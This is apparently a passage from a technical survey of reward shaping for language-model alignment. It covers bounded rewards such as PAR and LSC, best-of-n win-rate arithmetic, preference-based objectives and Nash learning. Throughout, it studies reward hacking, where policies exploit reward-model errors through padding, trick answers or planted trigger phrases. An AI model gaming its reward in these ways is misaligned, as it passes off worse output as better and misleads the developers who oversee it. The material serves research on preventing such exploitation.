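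When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the flattening above the threshold, the results hardly changed. When they removed the extra penalty below it, helpfulness dropped severely because the model began to dodge questions. At least in this setting, the extra penalty for bad answers mattered more than the diminishing returns for good ones.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the reward model's predicted chance that the policy's answer beats one from the starting model. For each prompt, the training program

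1. samples M answers from the starting model and scores them,
2. samples an answer from the policy and scores it,
3. subtracts each reference score from the policy's score and applies the sigmoid to each difference, and
4. averages the M results.

The reward is therefore

(1/M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m)),  where y₁ … y_M are the reference outputs

The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so its average reward starts at 0.5, and it can never exceed 1. PPO trains the policy on this reward with the usual KL penalty. Fu and colleagues used ten references by default, but a single one gave similar training curves. This makes sense because adding randomly sampled references reduces the noise in an answer's reward without changing its expected value.

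LSC and PAR treat answers above the reference similarly, but they treat answers below it very differently. The table gives the slope of each reward, which is roughly how much the reward rises when the score rises by one point.

| Score minus reference | Raw score | LSC | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| +4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

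LSC gives the strongest incentive to improve the worst answers, whereas PAR gives the strongest incentive to improve answers close to the reference and little incentive to make a very bad answer slightly better.

The raw-score run on Gemma2-2B described earlier was part of Fu and colleagues' main experiment, which used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They trained a model with each reward for one pass of PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each trained model's answers on a chat benchmark with the starting model's. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

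| Reward used in PPO | Win rate after one pass | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model would score 50% by definition, and its answers had an average length of 899. LSC thus prevented a collapse but finished slightly below the starting model, while PAR finished well above it.

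This doesn't show that the logarithm is harmful, because the two methods also used different references. PAR compared answers with ordinary samples from the starting model, while LSC used the 85th percentile of that model's scores, so LSC levels off at a higher score. If the starting model's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, an extra point far above both references raises LSC's reward about 1.7 times as much as PAR's, on average. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the logarithm's effect below the reference.

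### Whether the reference or the bound does the work

Min-max scaling complicates the case for references. It uses no reference output at all, only the lowest and highest scores seen so far in training:

(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

It still finished within four points of PAR. Standardising and clipping also adjust the score using running statistics, and both failed completely.

Standardising sets no ceiling, and clipping probably failed because its ceiling moves. If the policy's average score is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 3. Once training has raised the average to 6, the ceiling is 7, so the policy's score can keep rising into the range where the reward model is wrong. A fixed ceiling worked better. When Fu and colleagues capped the raw score at a set value, a lower cap reduced hacking.

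Min-max scaling doesn't really level off either. At any given moment it is linear, dividing every score by the range seen so far. If scores have ranged from −4 to 6, an extra point adds only 0.1 to the reward, which shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty as much as multiplying the penalty by ten. The range widens as the policy finds higher scores, so the penalty becomes relatively stronger just when hacking becomes likely. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient directly, from 0.01 to 0.1, also improved the win rate, which fits this explanation.

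PAR also shrinks the reward relative to the penalty, but that can't be its only advantage, because the run with the coefficient of 0.1 reached about the same proxy reward as PAR but had a consistently lower win rate. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass, the win rate fell under min-max scaling and stayed high under PAR.

Other tests varied the reference and the curve separately. Subtracting the reference without bounding the result did much worse than PAR, as did applying the sigmoid to the raw score without a reference. The researchers tried several other S-shaped curves, and each gave a higher win rate with a reference than without one. A bounded curve that started slowly and grew steeper at high scores led to hacking late in training, even with a reference. These results suggest that flattening the reward at high scores limits hacking, and that the reference makes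 the flattening begin at a suitable score for each prompt.

PAR's reward may level off a little late. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted chance of beating the starting model with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed well until the prediction reached about 0.8, after which the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 fell. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, where PAR's slope is still about two-thirds of its maximum. This may be why the 2026 version of the paper describes PAR as delaying reward hacking and giving developers more time to stop training.

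### Where the advantage shrinks

Stopping training early works about as well as PAR. Fu and colleagues also picked the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each run with the highest win rate on their test set. On the chat benchmark, the best checkpoint from raw-score training won 70.5% of the time, and the best from LSC won 72.2%. PAR's final model won 70.8%. Fu and colleagues accept that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. PAR is useful because a developer doesn't need a trustworthy outside judge to find the peak before the policy passes it. They also chose training settings that kept the proxy reward rising, which may have made plain PPO's collapse more severe than it would be in a cautious run.

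PAR's advantage over raw scores varied with the model and the algorithm. In further tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also trains a value model. The win rate ended at 40% with raw scores and about 74% with PAR. With GRPO, both rewards were stable on the same model. On Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, while with PAR it also declined but ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, PAR did slightly worse than raw scores under GRPO, at 81% against 84%, and showed no clear benefit under PPO. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

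Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, sometimes beat both. On Llama3.1-8B it reached about 74%, compared with 62% for PAR under GRPO.

The effect is small under GRPO partly because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three answers score 8, 9 and 10 against a reference of 5. PAR gives them 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993, so only 0.04 separates the best from the worst. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches these differences into advantages of −1.36, +0.35 and +1.01. Raw scores would give −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the incentive to keep raising the score is nearly the same. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies language-model agents trained with GRPO, proves that this division cancels the coefficient on a small added reward. The paper reports advantages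 of 5 to 9 standard deviations from such a signal.

Leaving out the division causes the opposite problem. *SHIFT* (2026) trained a video generator with a reward from a model that tells good videos from bad. The researchers applied a sigmoid to the model's output and subtracted the group mean without dividing. Most rewards were already close to 0 or 1, so the advantages almost vanished and training stalled. They went back to raw outputs and clipped the advantages instead. Their sigmoid had no reference, however, so the result doesn't show that a well-centred one would also have stalled training.

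Flattening the reward also doesn't identify what the policy is exploiting. Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model's score unbounded and subtract penalties for particular habits. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads a sample of the policy's answers and writes a penalty for any suspicious pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then deducts 0.5 for each listed habit in an answer. This raised the best checkpoint's benchmark score from 58.9 to 62.1 in creative writing and from 3.69 to 3.92 in clinical counselling. Fu and colleagues saw no such gain in peak performance from PAR. The two groups used different models and tasks, but their results suggest that finding specific exploits can improve the best policy, while a bound mainly slows its decline.

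### Why extreme scores are dangerous

The theoretical case for a bound is strongest when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty may then offer no protection. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million. A policy that writes such answers 0.1% of the time raises its average reward by 1,000, while its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02. The penalty averages over all outputs, so a rare change adds little to it, even if that change greatly raises the reward. If the reward could not exceed 1, the same change would gain at most 0.001.

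This argument depends on heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls only slowly as their size grows. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, for which a KL penalty can work, but they warn that future rewards may be different. As another remedy, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) keeps the reward unchanged and replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. The paper proves that this prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of reward distributions.

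Bounding the reward also limits how far the ideal policy can move from the starting model. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the starting model has no KL penalty and earns at least 0. Any other policy earns at most B, so it can be ideal only if its penalty, β · KL, is no more than B. The KL divergence of the ideal policy is therefore at most B / β. For PAR, B is 1, so a coefficient of 0.01 gives a limit of 100. This is very loose, since policies trained on the raw harmlessness score in the LSC experiments were already giving similar answers to different questions at a divergence of about 14. PAR's success probably comes more from its shrinking slope than from this limit.

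Neither argument covers an exploit that works near the reference. Suppose padding an answer adds 3 points to its score. If the answer was level with the reference, its reward under PAR rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which is nearly all the improvement available. If it was already 4 points ahead, the same padding adds less than 0.02 to its reward. Saturating rewards therefore reduce the incentive to add further exploits, but leave most of the incentive to find the first.

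### Bounded rewards without training

A reward model can also steer a language model while it writes, without changing its weights. In a method called ARGS, a program takes the most likely next tokens, scores the partial answer that each would produce, and picks the token with the best combination of probability and reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this method on Qwen3-8B in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. As they raised the weight on the reward, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2, the reward-model score rose, but the share of steered answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as unsteered ones fell below 40%. Capping each reward at 5 reduced this decline, and capping it at 2 prevented it.

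Wang, Lin and colleagues also asked which bounded reward would be best. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these at 1 and 2. With β = 1, using those values as rewards produces the neutral answer only 23% of the time, because the KL penalty preserves much of the original slant. Exaggerating the user's preference with rewards of 0 and 3 would raise that to 69%, which serves the user better than using the accurate values.

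If rewards must stay between 0 and B, the researchers prove that the best reward gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The right threshold for a prompt equals the average value of the answers the steered model gives. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write answers worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 3. If B / β is 1, the best threshold is about 3.6, so answers worth 4 or 5 earn the full reward. If B / β is 2, the threshold rises to about 4.1, and only the answer worth 5 earns it. The threshold, which serves as the reference, should be higher when the steering is stronger, and in both cases it is above the starting model's average.

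A hard threshold makes the reward jump when a score changes slightly, so in practice Wang, Lin and colleagues use a sigmoid centred on the threshold:

B · σ(α · (r − m))

Here m is the threshold, which they estimate from about ten candidates, and α sets the steepness. PAR with one reference has the same form, with B and α equal to 1 and the reference score in place of m. The theorem doesn't show that such a curve prevents hacking, because it treats the reward model's score as the user's true preference, and the researchers impose the bound separately, citing Fu and colleagues' results.

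The experiments test the choice of threshold more directly. With Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit, ARGS reached an average reward of 3.26 with raw scores, 3.29 with a simple cap, 3.30 with a sigmoid centred on the candidates' mean, and 3.40 with the calculated threshold. With controlled decoding, which uses a trained predictor of the final reward, the corresponding averages were 3.10, 2.96, 3.18 and 3.37. The simple cap did worse than raw scores there, perhaps because it treats all answers above the cap as equally good. Min-max scaling did worse than raw scores with both methods, reaching 3.14 with ARGS and 3.09 with controlled decoding.

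These averages come from the same reward model that steered the answers, so they can't rule out reward hacking. Some other checks are reassuring. The calculated threshold still did best in all three combinations tested in which one reward model steered and another scored the result. GPT-4 judged answers steered with the threshold at least as good as those from raw-score steering in 59% to 75% of comparisons. Those percentages count ties as successes, which makes the margin look larger than it is, since two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

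Reshaping a single reward has no effect on best-of-N sampling (called best-of-k above), because the program returns the highest-scoring candidate and an increasing curve never changes which candidate that is. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that the procedure can still be hacked when N is large, since the reward model is more likely to overrate at least one candidate when there are more of them. The paper's remedy is to penalise candidates that are unlikely under the starting model. Reshaping can affect the choice only when the program adds several rewards together, as in the LSC experiments, because applying a curve to each reward before adding them can change which candidate has the highest total.

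## Win rate against a fixed opponent

PAR rewards an answer with its predicted chance of beating an answer from the starting model. The average of that chance over everything the policy writes is a win rate, so PAR already trains for one. For a policy π and an opponent q, the win rate is

W(π, q) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)],  with y drawn from π and y′ from q

where the average also covers prompts. A tie counts as half a win, so a policy that plays against a copy of itself scores exactly 50%. The preference P can come from people, who don't always agree, or from a reward model that simply picks the higher score, in which case P is always 1, 0 or ½.

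### Why preference data lead to a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that pairwise preferences can support on their own. To collect these preferences, a developer picks the prompts and two sources of answers, and judges choose the better answer in each pair. They reason that an evaluation should be consistent with the judges' choices and weight them by how often each prompt and answer comes up, and they turn this idea into four requirements.

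| Requirement | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|
| With one prompt and one possible answer on each side, the model's mark rises with the chance that judges prefer its answer | Marks for length, which can favour an answer that everyone rejects |
| A model that acts like model 1 on 30% of occasions and like model 2 on the rest gets 30% of the first mark plus 70% of the second | Marks for giving the better answer in each stored pair a higher probability, since the model may rarely write either |
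| Marks average in the same way over a mixture of prompts | Grading a model by its worst prompt |
| Marks average in the same way over a mixture of opponents | Grading a model only against an opponent's best answers |

The proof uses the three averaging requirements to break any evaluation into single cases, each with one prompt x, one answer y and one opposing answer y′. The score in each case must be h(P(y ≻ y′ | x)), where h is an increasing function and P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that y is preferred to y′. Averaging these scores gives E[h(P(y ≻ y′ | x))], which Zhang and Ranganath call an h-win rate.

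The theorem does not specify h, and different choices give different rewards. If h(P) is P itself, the reward is the ordinary win rate, as in PAR. If h is the logarithm and the opponent is a single reference output, it is the LSC reward. If h is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), the Bradley–Terry formula turns it back into a difference in scores, so training on it amounts to training on raw scores. The theorem covers all three rewards, including the one that collapsed in Fu and colleagues' main experiment.

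Averaging the win rate, its logarithm or its log-odds across prompts can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A beats the opponent 70% of the time on each of two prompts, while policy B wins 99% of the time on one and 40% on the other. The average win rate is slightly higher for A (70% against 69.5%). The average logarithm is more clearly higher for A (−0.36 against −0.46), but the average log-odds is much higher for B (2.10 against 0.85).

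The requirement about mixing models is the most debatable. It rules out any evaluation that values variety, since a model that alternates between two equally good stories gets the same mark as one that always writes the first. It also rules out grading a model by its worst answer in a thousand, which a developer might reasonably care about most. The argument also covers only what preferences can support by themselves, and a developer who can check answers with a program has other evidence.

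### Why a win rate favours a single answer

Against a fixed opponent, each answer has its own chance of winning:

c(x, y) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)],  with y′ drawn from q

The policy's win rate on a prompt is Σ π(y | x) · c(x, y), an average of these chances weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. This is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when the policy always gives the answer most likely to win. If three answers win 40%, 60% and 70% of the time, the ideal policy always gives the third, and it would give a probability of zero even to an answer that won 69.9% of the time.

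A KL penalty prevents this. For each prompt, the formula behind LSC gives the ideal policy, now with c(x, y) as the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(c(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why the formula holds, take its logarithm and rearrange:

E[c(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, π* produces them 4%, 26% and 71% of the time, and its win rate is 66% instead of 70%.

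### Ranking answers against the starting model

When the opponent is the starting model and a reward model decides each comparison, c(x, y) is the fraction of the starting model's answers that y outscores. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this the calibrated reward in *InfAlign*. To estimate it, they drew 100 answers to each training prompt from the starting model, scored them, and counted how many the policy's answer beat. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, whose results a later section covers, uses essentially the same quantity.

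Subtracting a reference score cancels any constant that the reward model has added for a prompt. Ranking also cancels any stretching or squeezing of the scores, because applying an increasing function to them doesn't change their order. Balashankar and colleagues found a lot of distortion when they scored 100 answers to each of ten helpfulness prompts. The relationship between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. However, a rank doesn't show by how much one answer beats another. Once an answer outscores all 100 stored answers, its estimated rank is 1 and its calibrated reward can't increase any further.

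By definition, a tenth of the starting model's answers fall in its top tenth, so if ties are rare, their ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and reward model. The ideal policy's win rate and KL divergence can therefore be calculated from β alone. With β = 0.1, the win rate against the starting model is 90% and the divergence is about 1.30.

### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling makes the same trade-off without training. It draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the opponent's answer is one more sample from that model, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n loses only when the opponent's answer scores highest, so its win rate is n / (n + 1).

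The KL divergence takes one more step. For an answer of rank u to be the program's choice, the other n − 1 must all rank lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). The answer could be any of the n draws, so best-of-n makes it n · u^(n−1) times as likely as the starting model does. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers the program returns:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1) / n

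The last step uses the fact that the average of log u over those answers is −1/n.

| n | Win rate against the starting model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 14 points to the win rate and 1.20 to the divergence, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 4 points but 1.34 to the divergence. Each further fourfold increase removes about three-quarters of the remaining losses and adds nearly log 4, or 1.39, to the divergence. A developer who watches only the win rate could conclude that the policy has almost stopped changing when it is drifting as fast as before.

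Best-of-n also has only slightly higher divergence than the ideal policy with the same win rate. With nine candidates, it wins 90% of the time at a divergence of 1.31, compared with 1.30 for the ideal policy.

The same arithmetic limits a simpler kind of training, in which a developer collects pairs of answers from the starting model and trains it to imitate the winners. Zhang and Ranganath prove that perfect imitation would achieve a win rate of 0.5 plus twice the variance of c(x, y) across the starting model's answers. If the ranks are evenly spread, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is two-thirds, the same as for best-of-2, because the winner of a pair is the best of two answers. When judges disagree with one another, the variance is smaller, and so is the gain.

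### Winning without improving

The formula n / (n + 1) holds for any reward model that produces no ties, including one that scores answers arbitrarily. With such a model, best-of-64 would win 98.5% of comparisons judged by the arbitrary scores, but on average 50% of those judged by any sensible standard. A win rate is therefore evidence of quality only if the judge is independent of the reward used to select the answers or train the model.

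Real reward models are right most of the time, which makes the failure harder to notice. Suppose 99% of the starting model's answers have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true quality of 0 but contain a trick that makes the reward model score them above all the rest. The answer that best-of-n returns then has an average true quality of 0.50 with one candidate, 0.77 with four and 0.80 with 16. With 64 candidates the average falls to 0.52, because nearly half of the batches contain the trick, and with 256 it falls to 0.08. The win rate according to the reward model rises throughout, exactly as in the table.

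*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) states the general version in terms of regret, which is how far a policy's average true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. As n grows, best-of-n's win rate under the flawed reward approaches 100%, while its regret can grow in proportion to ε · √n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting model's answers. This worst-case lower bound on regret comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As n increased, best-of-n's accuracy first improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

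Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found this pattern on GSM8K with three newer small models. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems. The selected answers' average score rose with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell, so the best n could not be found from the scores. They propose using problems where one answer's correctness is known to estimate the true improvement over the starting model for each n. The developer then uses the n with the highest lower confidence bound, or a single sample if no bound is above zero. With Qwen3.5-4B and a weak reward model, this rule made harmful choices less often than picking the n with the highest estimate, and always using 256 candidates did badly.

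Best-of-n does better when it is judged by its win rate on true quality than by its average true reward. Sriraman and Block measure a reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner from two of the starting model's answers. They prove that with a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case guarantee that any method can offer using only samples and scores. Huang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion because they studied average true reward, which depends on the size of each loss. Win rate does not, so a policy that is slightly better than its opponent 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time has a 99% win rate. The two results are compatible, and Huang and colleagues' result is the relevant one when the size of a loss matters.

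Sriraman and Block's penalty on unlikely answers has a simple solution: draw many candidates and return a random one from the top 1/M. With M = 8 and plenty of candidates, this wins 93.75% of the time, the same as best-of-15. But it makes no answer more than 8 times as likely as before, whereas best-of-15 can make one 15 times as likely. In the example above, it would return a trick answer 8% of the time, compared with 14% for best-of-15, and drawing more candidates would not raise the 8%. Its KL divergence is slightly higher than best-of-15's (2.08 against 1.77), so a lower divergence doesn't guarantee better protection against rare exploits.

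Jain and colleagues instead add random noise to each score before choosing the highest. They introduced the noise to protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model, but with many candidates it has the same effect as a KL penalty. In the extreme case where all answers are equally good, scores differ only because of the reward model's errors. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, ordinary best-of-n approaches a 100% win rate under these scores as candidates are added, and the winner's score becomes increasingly inflated. With noise of scale 1, the win rate levels off at 76% and the average inflation at one point.

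### When the opponent matters

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opposing answer. The answer with the highest score therefore has the highest win rate against any opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if there is no KL penalty and the model is flexible enough to give the best answer to every prompt, the ideal policies are the same for every opponent and every choice of h.

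With a KL penalty, the choice of opponent changes the ideal policy even under Bradley–Terry. Suppose two answers score 1 and 3 and start out equally likely, with β = 0.1. Against an opponent that scores −1, they win 88% and 98% of the time, and the ideal policy favours the better answer by about 3 to 1. Against an opponent that scores 2, they win 27% and 73% of the time, and the ideal policy favours the better answer by about 100 to 1. A weak opponent therefore has the same drawback as a reference that is set too low. Public benchmarks also have this problem, as a later section explains.

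Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption. If judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it requires them to prefer A to C 78% of the time. Real preferences needn't fit this pattern and can even form a cycle. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, describe two ways this can happen. One is a judge who compares options on three features and picks whichever is better on two. Applied to answers, the rule could work like this:

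| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Such a cycle can also arise from combining the views of several people. If the three columns are the rankings of three consistent judges, each of these results is a two-to-one majority. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

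Suppose each of these preferences holds 90% of the time. If the opponent always writes A, the best reply is C. If it always writes B, the best reply is A, and if it always writes C, the best reply is B. Against a mixed opponent that writes A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, A wins 54% of the time, B 38% and C 58%, so the best reply is C. Training against this opponent without a KL penalty would produce a policy that always writes C, and a rival that always wrote B would beat that policy 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model would not help, since with equal data on each pair it would give all three answers the same score.

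### An opponent that moves

Replacing the opponent with the newly trained policy doesn't solve the problem by itself. If each new policy is the best reply to the last, the sequence runs C, B, A, C and never settles. The usual solution is to look for a policy that does well against its worst possible opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of W(π, π′)

A policy that wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent is part of a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the cyclic example, this policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each and wins exactly 50% against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent that copies it will win half the time.

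Nash learning from human feedback trains towards such an equilibrium with an added KL penalty. In each round of self-play preference optimisation, the policy plays against its latest version, and training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate. With a step size of 1, one round changes shares of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 52%, 27% and 22%. A's share rises even though C has the highest win rate, because A's win rate is also above average. In a cycle like this one, the shares keep circling, and only their average over many rounds is guaranteed in theory to approach the equilibrium. Direct Nash Optimization, described earlier, belongs to the same family.

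These methods have several drawbacks. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 120. A policy always wins 50% of the time against itself, so developers still need a fixed opponent to measure improvement. An equilibrium also guarantees only that no rival wins more than half the time, not that the answers are good. Zhang and Ranganath add that the ordinary win rate makes one player's gain the other's loss, which learning from preferences doesn't require. With a different h, such as the logarithm, the game no longer has this property.

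Colaço Carr and colleagues report that Nash methods have consistently beaten score-based methods in short tasks, but that earlier methods become inefficient when an agent acts over many steps. A standard way to compute the equilibrium treats each complete rule of behaviour as a separate strategy. With only ten situations and four possible actions in each, there are 4^10 strategies, or about a million. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead define preferences over single steps (a situation and an action) and average them over time. They prove that the agent then needs to consider only its current situation, not its whole history, and that a linear program with 51 variables finds the equilibrium in the ten-situation case. For larger problems they use an iterative method that needs four times as many rounds to halve its error. They tested a neural-network version on 13 tasks. The gain in efficiency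 depends on judging steps separately, which may not suit a conversation or an essay that people can judge only as a whole.

### Training for more than one attempt

The policy with the best win rate for single answers may not be the best one to use with best-of-n. If a program keeps only the best of four answers, three can be poor without affecting the result, so a policy that takes more risks may do better. For safety, a policy's worst answers matter most, because an attacker can ask for a harmful answer many times and keep the worst reply.

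Balashankar and colleagues prove that, however people will use the model, the reward can be transformed so that ordinary training with a KL penalty gives the policy with the best win rate after selection. The exact transformation is impractical to compute for a large model. But ranks are spread evenly for every prompt, so the researchers could compare candidate transformations on a toy model and carry the results over. For best-of-4, the reward e^(10u), where u is the calibrated reward, came close to the best possible. With this reward, moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 55 times as much reward as moving one from the 50th percentile to the 60th. For worst-of-4, the reward −e^(−10u) puts the same emphasis on the bottom of the range.

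They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, decided the winners. At similar KL divergences, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. Worst-of-4 win rates were up to 5% higher on harmlessness. The calibrated reward without a transformation also gave better single-answer win rates than the competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summarisation. This reward performed about as well as GRPO, which has to score a new group of answers every time.

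The researchers also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking, but their test in the appendix supports this only weakly. In the reward model's training data, they added a phrase to the start of every preferred answer, using "Sure" for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness. In the test data they added the phrase to the rejected answers instead, so a reward model that relied on the phrase would score the wrong answer higher. The calibrated reward models remained more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

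This test measures how well reward models choose between answers, not what a policy does when trained on them. The result is also puzzling, because the paper proves that calibration preserves the order of answers to the same prompt. Apart from ties, converting a model's scores to exact ranks cannot change which of two answers scores higher, so a trick answer that the original reward model ranks first stays first. The researchers trained the calibrated and uncalibrated reward models separately, so the difference in accuracy probably comes from that training.

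### When optimisation matters more than the objective

Zhang and Ranganath tested how much the choice of objective matters in practice. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two collections of conversations. For each, they varied h (ordinary win rate, logarithm or log-odds), the strength of the KL penalty, and the source of the preferences, which gave 72 combinations. They used a separate judge model to label the training preferences and to measure the final win rates against the starting model. In a third of the runs, the policy trained directly on this judge's preferences.

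No choice of h was consistently best. Ordinary training on Bradley–Terry scores had the highest win rate on each collection, at 70.5% and 66.7%, but the closest alternatives were within the margin of error. Weakening the KL penalty should allow a higher win rate, but it did so only in some cases. In one set of runs with the ordinary win rate as the training objective, reducing β from 1 to 0.001 raised the measured win rate from 43% to 70%. When h was the logarithm and the source of preferences was the same, this reduction lowered the measured win rate from 67% to 38%.

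Training on the final judge's own preferences didn't help reliably either. With the log-odds and the weakest penalty, it produced a win rate of 42% on one collection, while the imperfect reward model produced 70.5%. Reward hacking can't explain the 42%, because the same judge supplied the training signal and the final verdict. The training algorithm must have failed to find a good policy. Across all runs, success at reducing the training loss predicted the final win rate (p < 0.001), while h, β and the source of preferences did not. These results come from one small model and one implementation of PPO, which estimated each win rate from a single pair of samples. The choice of objective might matter more with a steadier algorithm.

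DPO is easier to optimise, but its loss predicts the win rate poorly. The loss can improve because the policy ranks pairs of answers in the dataset more accurately, even as it starts to write worse answers that aren't in the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate and repeating reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. The size of each update depends on the gaps between scores, and a correct ranking can have gaps too small to learn from. The paper also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

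## Improvement over a baseline when the true reward is uncertain

When there is a single reward to maximise, subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the best policy unchanged. This stops being true if a developer has several hypotheses about the true reward and plans for the worst of them. Suppose there are two hypotheses and three options, one of which is to keep the baseline:

| Option | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 | Worst value | Worst improvement |
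|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 8 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Y | 11 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

X has the highest worst-case value, but if hypothesis 1 is true, it is 2 points worse than the baseline. Y has the highest worst-case improvement, and it beats the baseline by 1 point under either hypothesis.

Adding 10 to every value under hypothesis 2 leaves the gaps between the options unchanged. X is now worth 8 under hypothesis 1 and 14 under hypothesis 2, while Y is worth 11 under both, so the worst-case value rule switches from X to Y. The improvement rule still picks Y because the improvements haven't changed.

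Learned rewards have this problem because they have no natural zero. A worst-case rule that uses the raw scores of several reward models depends on each model's arbitrary zero point.

Averaging over the hypotheses would avoid the problem. With equal weights, X and Y are both worth 6 and the baseline is worth 5, so subtracting the baseline from both leaves them tied. But when options are judged by their worst case, subtracting the baseline can change which hypothesis is worst for an option, because the baseline's value varies between hypotheses.

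### The objective and its guarantee

In general, the developer solves

maximise over π the minimum over r in H of [J(π, r) − J(π_b, r)]

where H is the set of hypotheses, π_b is the baseline policy and J(π, r) is the average reward of policy π if r is the true reward. The baseline policy scores zero under every hypothesis, so the maximum cannot be negative. If H contains the true reward, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. The argument also requires that the baseline policy be one of the available choices.

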